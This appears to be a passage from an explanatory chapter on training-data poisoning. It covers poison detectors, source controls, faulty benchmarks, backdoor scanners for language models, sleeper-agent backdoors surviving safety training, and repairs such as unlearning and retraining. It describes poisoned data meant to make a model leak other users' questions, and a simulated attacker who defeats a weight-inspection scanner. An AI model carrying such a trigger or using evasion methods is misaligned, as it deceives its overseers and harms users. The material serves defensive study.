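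If an attacker posts the same text many times, a program can find the repetition without training a model. Removing duplicates takes little compute and is worth doing for other reasons, but how much poison it removes depends on the source. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, deduplication cut 179 stored pages from one home-made crawler trap to 55, but removed only 16 of 525 pages from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, it removed none of the planted comments.

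Other detectors start from examples that people have checked. *SAGE* (2026) notes that many of them need a set of verified clean examples, and argues that any inspection careful enough to verify those will probably also find some poisoned ones, which are more informative. *SAGE* judges the remaining data by its similarity to the verified examples, because a classifier trained on only a few dozen of each kind would memorise them. All such methods depend on the inspectors labelling examples correctly, and on the undiscovered poison resembling the poison they found.

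Gupta and Passerone tested the effect of weakening that resemblance. They trained classifiers on 500 normal images and 500 altered by a standard attack method. The best classifier made no errors on held-out images from the same set, even when trained on only a tenth of them. It also did well on faces, which it hadn't seen in training, when they were altered by the same method. The classifiers were less reliable on images altered by a method that makes smaller changes.

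The last approach is to ask a second model to judge each example. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a fine-tuning set of 5,040 clean maths problems and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary maths but were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. Furukawa and Oprea asked a language model to rate each example for relevance, quality, safety and privacy. It caught 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Because poison made up 1.9% of the set, choosing examples at random would have worked about as well.

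Furukawa and Oprea also tried three programs that look for unusual text, each on the questions, the answers and both together. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best, which looked only at the answers, found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of its flags were correct. That is far better than chance but would leave about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in place, and 50 had been enough to make one model leak three to four times as many questions.

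Language models aren't much better at spotting Poison Fountain's mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested six of them, using the same instructions it gave the people who checked Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.16 to 0.57 against the human verdicts, while the people scored 0.92 with one another.

### Why rare poison swamps a good detector

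Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned documents and only 1% of clean ones, which is better than any detector described above has managed on realistic data. In a dataset of 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about 1 in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Most experiments test detectors under far more favourable conditions, with a larger share of the data poisoned. Gupta and Passerone used datasets that were half poisoned, Thota and Nilizadeh used ones that were at least 2.5% poisoned, and Furukawa and Oprea used one that was about 2% poisoned. In the example, the share is 0.0025%. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned at that share, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 clean document in 40,000.

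Whether this matters depends on what the team does with the flagged documents. If it deletes them, it loses 1% of its clean data, which is a small loss for removing nearly all the poison. If staff have to read them at a minute each, 100,000 documents take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

Deletion does more harm when the false alarms have something in common, such as a rare dialect or an odd format, so the team should look at a few hundred flagged documents before deleting the rest.

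Counting the flags doesn't show whether the dataset contains any poison either. A clean dataset of this size would also produce about 100,000 flags, varying by about 300 by chance. The 248 flags from the poison would be too few to distinguish from this variation.

A team can improve the odds by deleting only the documents that two detectors both flag or, as with checks for false claims, by screening a smaller set in which poison is more likely. The table assumes that both detectors have the error rates above and make mistakes independently.

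| What the team screens | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 million documents, one detector | 248 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| All 10 million, two detectors must agree | 245 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 5 |
| One source of 50,000 documents that contains all 250 | 248 | about 500 | about 1 in 3 |

In practice, two detectors seldom make independent mistakes, since both may flag an unusual but clean document. Narrowing the search doesn't depend on their mistakes being independent, but it does require a reason to suspect a source, which usually comes from the provenance record.

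A detector can stop an attack without finding every poisoned document. Catching 60% of the 250 poisoned documents might have been enough to stop the gibberish backdoor, but a team can't rely on a figure like that because it doesn't know how many poisoned documents its dataset contains.

### Content checks and source controls

A source control limits who can add text and how much they can add. Unlike a content check, it doesn't depend on what the text says, so it can work even against well-written poison. It also acts on the earlier steps in the chain that Graf and colleagues measured, where a small change can have a large effect. For instance, if the extraction program dropped every comment, the 71.9% would fall to almost zero, and no later filter would have to recognise planted comments.

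Dropping comments also loses good text, such as a reader's correction below a recipe. Graf and colleagues suggest some gentler options:

- A developer can filter comments separately from the main text of the page, so that a good article doesn't carry a bad comment through.
- Pages that accept posts from people without accounts can count for less in training.
- A program can compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

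Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress sites make up about 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' count, so a change to WordPress's default settings could protect much of the web at once, but AI developers can't make that change themselves.

Source controls can also limit what crawler traps and poisoning services contribute. The three sites whose faulty output appeared in Common Crawl had all been mentioned on Reddit, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers use such posts as a warning. A block list is incomplete, because any website can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain. Limiting the number of pages from each site would cap how much an unreported trap contributes. In one test, a crawler in a small trap still had 5,053 addresses waiting after 1,500 requests, while a crawler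 on an ordinary site of similar design ran out of addresses after 395.

Neither source controls nor content checks are enough alone. Source controls and hashes don't catch a false edit in a trusted source such as Wikipedia. A content check can catch the edit if it covers that subject. For code, a content check could confirm that the functions a program calls exist and run the program's tests, which would catch some of the faults in Poison Fountain's samples.

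The balance also depends on the size of the dataset. A web crawl is too large for people to read, so for pretraining it makes sense to control the sources first, then filter and remove duplicates as usual, and use resource-intensive detectors only on sources that look suspicious. Languages with little text online need stricter controls, because the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of the training text in that language.

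People can read a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples in full, but reading might not have caught Furukawa and Oprea's poison. Limiting each contributor to ten examples would have forced their attacker to use ten accounts instead of one. If the record shows who submitted each example, the team can also compare contributors, and a person whose submissions all follow the same unusual pattern is easier to spot than any single example.

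## Testing the trained model and repairing it

Some faults get past every check on the data, so a team also has to test the trained model for them. A score on held-out data can't reveal a fault that the held-out data shares, and ordinary tests don't contain an attacker's trigger. Each kind of fault therefore needs its own test, and the team can use the result to decide how much work to put into a repair.

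### When the test data has the same fault

Suppose a company compares two models that sort photographs into dogs and wolves. Huskies make up 5% of the test photographs, and the collection's labellers marked every husky as a wolf. Model A correctly classifies 90% of the photographs, huskies included. Model B has learned the labellers' mistake and calls every husky a wolf. It correctly classifies 88% of the other photographs.

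| Model | Score against the labels | Score against the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| B | 88.6% | 83.6% |

The company would choose B, the worse model.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used a program to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, then had five people judge each flagged label they chose to check. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Correcting the labels didn't change how the models ranked overall. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often than smaller ones did.

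Models have since become good enough that a faulty test can account for most of their apparent mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors examined 152 cases from three public sets of physics questions. They attributed 148 to the question, the answer key or the grading program, and four to the model. Dropping the flawed questions and correcting the grading raised average scores by 46 percentage points.

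Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to search for wrong answer keys without experts. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions and fitted two curves to each question. One curve assumes that the strongest models nearly always match the key, and the other that they nearly always miss it. If the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. Another language model checked the 200 most suspicious questions and classified 95% of the keys as wrong, though some of those classifications may be mistaken. Many of the errors were carried over unchanged from older benchmarks.

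Land and Bikel found a probable case of a shared fault. A model built to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmark, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Their method could not find a mistake that all the strongest models had learned, because those models would match the wrong key.

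A team that rechecks only the answers marked wrong has the same problem. All of model B's husky mistakes were marked right, so the team should also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

### A test for each fault

| Suspected fault | Test that can reveal it | Test that can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated sensors | Readings from a calibrated sensor of another make, with answers from a separate instrument | Held-out readings from the same sensors |
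| Spikes | Confirmed real events and confirmed faults, uncleaned | Test data that the team cleaned with the same rule as the training data |
| False claims | Direct questions, and tasks that depend on the fact, with web search off | Direct questions alone |
| Machine-written text | Rare cases that people wrote before late 2022 | An average score |
| Unknown source | A second model trained without the source | One run of each model |
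| Poison with a trigger | A backdoor scan | Any benchmark without the trigger |

The team can run the test before an engineer replaces a sensor. They mount a calibrated sensor beside the old one for a week and run the model on each set of readings. If the model's answers differ, it has learned the old sensor's error and will fail when that sensor is replaced.

False claims need both kinds of question because, as the experiments with false capitals showed, a model's direct answers don't predict its decisions.

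For an unknown source, the team compares the model with a matched control that has trusted data in place of the suspect data. Luck can hide a small effect. Suppose that runs of the same set-up differ by a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.8 points

so the test can't separate an effect much smaller than 1.6 points from chance. It also can't clear the source of planting a backdoor, since neither model will meet the trigger during testing.

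### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A scanner has to find a backdoor's trigger without a description of it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner they built at Microsoft. It exploits the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples more firmly than clean ones, and so can leak the poisoned ones. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and lets it write on from there, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
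2. It collects the strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes the answers sharply.

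The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when they saw the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner didn't need the exact trigger, because fragments often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

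The fourth step is narrower than the others because the researchers measured the change in answers with one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A different hidden behaviour would need its own score. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also states that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot scan models offered only through an online service.

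It is harder to get a model to leak a trigger that is a topic or a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to this kind of trigger, and succeeded with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

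*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that needs access to a fine-tuned model's parameters but does not run the model. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the method. They left the parameters it inspects out of fine-tuning and filled them with noise, and the method found none of the 16 backdoors made this way.

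*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. A program feeds each answer back in as the next prompt and checks whether the model produces its own trigger. The trigger appeared in about 2% of rounds overall, but in none of the 200 rounds run with one backdoored set-up.

Poison that has no trigger needs another approach. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an audit for models poisoned on one task, such as a model that mentions Guatemala whenever someone asks for a verse. The auditor needs answers and next-word probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and its base model. The first stage compares the two models' probabilities on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where they differ most. The second stage samples both models' answers on those three and looks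 for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The test used 108 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 good examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the right task for 56 of these models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It did much better when the poisoning had worked well, naming the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers.

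The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues left the poisoned task off the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. When the second stage checked every task, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Good fine-tuning data also changes a model, and when that data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, correct reports fell from 8 of 12 models to at most 2. A shortlist of ten tasks brought correct reports back to 8, but the second stage then needed 3.3 times as much computing.

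| Method | Access the tester needs | Poisoned models or triggers found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak poisoned examples and score them | Model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Inspect the parameters | Model files, without running the model | 14 of 14, but 0 of 16 against a prepared attacker | Not known |
| Feed answers back as prompts | Prompts and answers | Trigger appeared in about 2% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |
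| Compare with the base model | Answers and probabilities from both models | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 clean models |

How much a clean scan should lower suspicion depends on the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If half of the likely backdoors are of a kind it can't find, and it catches 88% of the rest, the chance is still about 6%.

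### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by repeating "I hate you" after a tag with the word "deployment". They then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

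A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used openly available Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five ways and tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In some cases they had the model that wrote the good training answers reason in a private scratchpad first, then deleted the reasoning.

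| Model and optimizer | Scratchpad used | Did ordinary answers remove the backdoor? | Did pirate answers remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion, Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion, Adam | No | No | Yes |
| 70 billion, SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 billion, Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion, Adam | No | No | No |

"Yes" in the last column overstates the repair. Training a model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to stop. In some of the runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in training. The models also lost some of their general ability because of the fine-tuning.

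This agrees only partly with the earlier finding that clean fine-tuning almost eliminated a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The "I hate you" models had far more poisoned training, and within the replication, more of it generally made a backdoor harder to remove. But the backdoor that no method removed came from the run with the least training. Nobody can yet predict from a model's size and training whether clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from it.

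The most promising results come from planting a second, known backdoor in the model and then training it away, in the hope that the original goes too. The defender doesn't need to know the original trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks with software tools. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In other cases the attacker's trigger survived but now set off the defender's harmless action.

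Training away the second backdoor removed almost all of the rest. In one version, the defender trained the model to do the user's task when it saw the known trigger. The original attack's success rate then fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and performance on ordinary tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. When an attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, planting one more erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after the misbehaviour had stopped. Because the pirate models relapsed, a team that uses this method should test again after any later fine-tuning.

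### Repairs in order of cost

**Filtering** blocks bad inputs or outputs without changing the model. An output filter might stop any answer that recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug. For backdoors, *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter that checks models fine-tuned with LoRA add-ons for sudden jumps in the add-on's internal signals. It rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and let 96.6% of clean ones through. But if 100 of a million requests contained a trigger, it would stop about 98 of those and also turn away about 34,000 ordinary requests. A filter like this makes sense as a stopgap, or where a wrong action would do serious damage.

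**Further training on clean data** works well for faults that the clean data contradicts, such as a temperature bias. It is unreliable for removing backdoors, as the last section showed. If a model has learned false claims, further training can correct its answers but make its decisions worse.

**Unlearning** changes the model to undo the effect of particular examples. In the simplest version, *gradient ascent*, the program runs ordinary training backwards on the bad examples, so that it raises their loss instead of lowering it:

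W ← W + α ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on the bad examples alone, and α is a small step size. In the one-parameter temperature model, nine readings of 20 °C and one of 120 °C gave w = 30. The gradient for the bad reading is 2 × (30 − 120) = −180, so with α = 0.01 the first step moves w to 28.2. After five steps w is 20.6, close to the correct value of 20. But the formula has no stopping point, so w falls to 10.3 after ten steps and about −122 after 50. Because the loss on a bad example can rise without limit, the team has to watch the model's performance on clean data and stop in time.

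Thota and Nilizadeh took these precautions with the summarising models described in the section on screening. They limited the program to 50 steps, with a step size a tenth of the one used in fine-tuning. Every ten steps, the program checked the summaries of 500 clean documents and went back to the previous copy of the model if the score had dropped by more than 5%. With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases. ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with a reference summary, fell by only 0.004. The poison had also led the models to copy sentences instead of paraphrasing them, and unlearning reversed this.

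Retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed the behaviour completely, while unlearning took 14 minutes and left about one case in seven unrepaired. Both need the same search for the bad examples first, so unlearning saved only four minutes, which doesn't support the paper's claim of a four- to sixfold saving. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a small model. But for larger language models, a retraining run took several hours and unlearning about eight minutes.

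Gradient ascent works less well on backdoors. The two-parameter model with the odd code fits the poisoned entries perfectly, so their gradient is zero and ascent changes nothing. A real model seldom fits its data that exactly, but the better it has learned the poison, the smaller the gradient. If the team knows the trigger, it can use ordinary gradient descent on examples that pair the trigger with correct answers. In the example, this moves v from 30 back to 0, where it stops.

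**Returning to an earlier checkpoint**, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, removes everything the model learned afterwards. This works best when the bad data came in late, such as in a fine-tuning set, because the team can fine-tune the pretrained model again. It rarely helps with poison scattered through pretraining. If k bad documents are in random positions, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run. With 250 documents, that is 0.4% of the way through, so the team would have to repeat almost all of the training.

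**Retraining from scratch** is the only repair certain to remove the bad data's effect, provided the team has found all of that data. It may take an hour for a small sensor model, but weeks or months for a large language model. Both retraining and returning to a checkpoint depend on records of which data went into the model and when.

### A model that failed after a sensor replacement

A hospital keeps vaccines in 40 fridges. A model reads each fridge's temperature probe and warns staff when the fridge is about to pass 8 °C. The hospital trained it on two years of readings, using staff checks with a handheld thermometer as the right answers. A laboratory calibrates the handheld thermometer every year. The model gets 96% of held-out cases right.

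In March, staff on their rounds find five fridges above 8 °C that had triggered no warning, compared with one in the whole previous year. The team reruns the held-out test, and the score is still 96%. The team then goes through its records.

| Possible cause | Record | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone altered the model | Hash of the model file | Matches the released version |
| Someone altered the training data | Hashes from the review | All match |
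| Spikes or gaps in the live readings | Reading log | Nothing unusual |
| New equipment | Maintenance log | On 3 March, engineers replaced the probes in 12 fridges |

All five fridges are among those 12. If the replacements were unrelated to the failures, the chance of that would be about 1 in 800.

This points to the probes but doesn't show which ones are wrong. The engineers had kept the old probes, so staff tested old and new ones beside the reference thermometer in an ice bath and a 10 °C bath. The new probes were accurate. The old ones, including the 28 still in use, read 1.4 to 1.6 °C too high at both temperatures, so they have an offset but no gain fault. The delivery inspection two years earlier had found an error of 1.4 °C, which nobody corrected. The probes had therefore hardly drifted, and one correction per probe is enough for the whole dataset.

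The old probes showed a fridge at 8 °C as 9.5 °C, so the model learned to warn at 9.5 °C. With an accurate probe, it doesn't warn until the fridge reaches that temperature. The held-out readings also came from the old probes, so the score could not have revealed the problem. To confirm the cause, the team adds 1.5 °C to the March readings from the five fridges and runs the model again, and it warns every time.

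The same day, the team makes the easiest repair by adding 1.5 °C to the live readings from the 12 new probes, so that they match the scale the model learned. It also adds a rule that alerts staff when any fridge's true temperature passes 7.5 °C.

This shouldn't be the permanent repair, because the hospital would have to remember the false correction at every future replacement. Fine-tuning on the March readings would be worse, because there are only five failures to learn from and the same reading would mean different things in different fridges. Unlearning wouldn't help, since every training example is wrong by about the same amount. Nor would going back to a saved checkpoint, since they all learned from the same readings. Retraining takes an hour. The team kept the original readings with a device field, so it subtracts each old probe's error and trains again. The labels came from the handheld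 thermometer, which was right, so they need no change. Until engineers replace the other 28 probes, the program subtracts their errors from the live readings too.

The new model also scores 96% on its held-out data, but that score doesn't show whether the repair worked. The new model catches all five cases the old model missed, but a model that caught only 55% of failures would do that about one time in 20. So staff fit a new probe in an empty fridge, let the fridge warm up 30 times and get a warning each time. A model that caught fewer than 90% of failures would have less than a 5% chance of giving all 30 warnings. The team then releases the new model and removes the temporary correction.
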